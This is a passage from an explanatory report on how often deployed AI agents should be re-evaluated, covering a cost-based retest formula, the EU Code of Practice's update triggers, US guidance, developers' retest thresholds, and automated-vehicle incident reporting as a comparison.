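$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}.$$

For example, a test might cost $800, the success rate might typically move by one percentage point a week, and being wrong by four points might cost $400 a week. The cost of being wrong rises with the square of the error, so $\kappa$ is $400/16 = 25$, and the best interval is eight weeks. If the success rate moves by two points a week, the best interval falls to four weeks. The formula ignores sampling error. For a test of 79 tasks and a success rate of about 90%, including it would shorten the interval from eight weeks to about six.

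The hardest number to find is $\kappa$, and the study didn't calculate a best testing interval for micro1 because it lacked the costs. In its model, testing also has no value if the company wouldn't act on the result. A company that can't repair, restrict or switch off its agent before July gains little from a test in May.

### What official rules and developers' frameworks require

The most detailed official text on updating evaluations is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It applies to developers of the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's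 powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The code combines all three kinds of rule. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months. They also monitor models after release, and they must update the report sooner if something seriously undermines its reasoning. The listed examples include:

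- further training, more computing power when the model runs, or access to additional tools
- a significant change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss
- developments that make earlier evaluations a poor guide to the real world.

If the developer plans a change to the model that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

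None of these examples explicitly includes a third party changing a website or tool the model already uses. The refund agent's new `reason_code` isn't an additional tool. A large enough change arguably falls under the last example, but the developer would have to decide whether it does. The developer can also skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, which may be true even when many websites have.

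The code requires developers to list in the report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold, much as Mirto and colleagues recommend. These could include changes to outside services. But the code concerns risks such as large-scale harm, so a shop couldn't use even a fully updated report to check whether its agent can still issue refunds.

US guidance is less specific. According to Srivastava, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and includes monitoring after deployment among its goals, but it doesn't set out how test evidence should lead to a decision. US bank regulators expect banks to validate their models before use and keep monitoring them, but a footnote in the regulators' revised April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. For medical devices that use AI, Mirto and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration's final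 guidance on change control plans. These plans cover changes the manufacturer intends to make, so an unexpected change by an outside service would need a separate rule.

AI developers have also tied their retest intervals to changes in the model. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods) and every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had accumulated. Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities, and neither based its intervals on changes to websites.

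### How regulators follow automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators also combine rules about changes with monitoring. In the EU, a manufacturer that changes an approved type of vehicle must tell the authority that approved it, which decides whether more tests are needed. EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report safety problems that occur in service. In the United States, a 2021 order from the road safety regulator NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

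The reporting duties apply even if the manufacturer hasn't changed anything. If a city changes the layout of a junction and an automated car crashes there, the report can show that the old test results no longer cover that road. The European Commission's code has a similar duty for AI models, with deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, but only for serious incidents such as deaths, major cyberattacks or serious damage to property. A refund agent that stops working after an API update would rarely cause harm on that scale, so the company that uses it has to record those failures and act on them itself.
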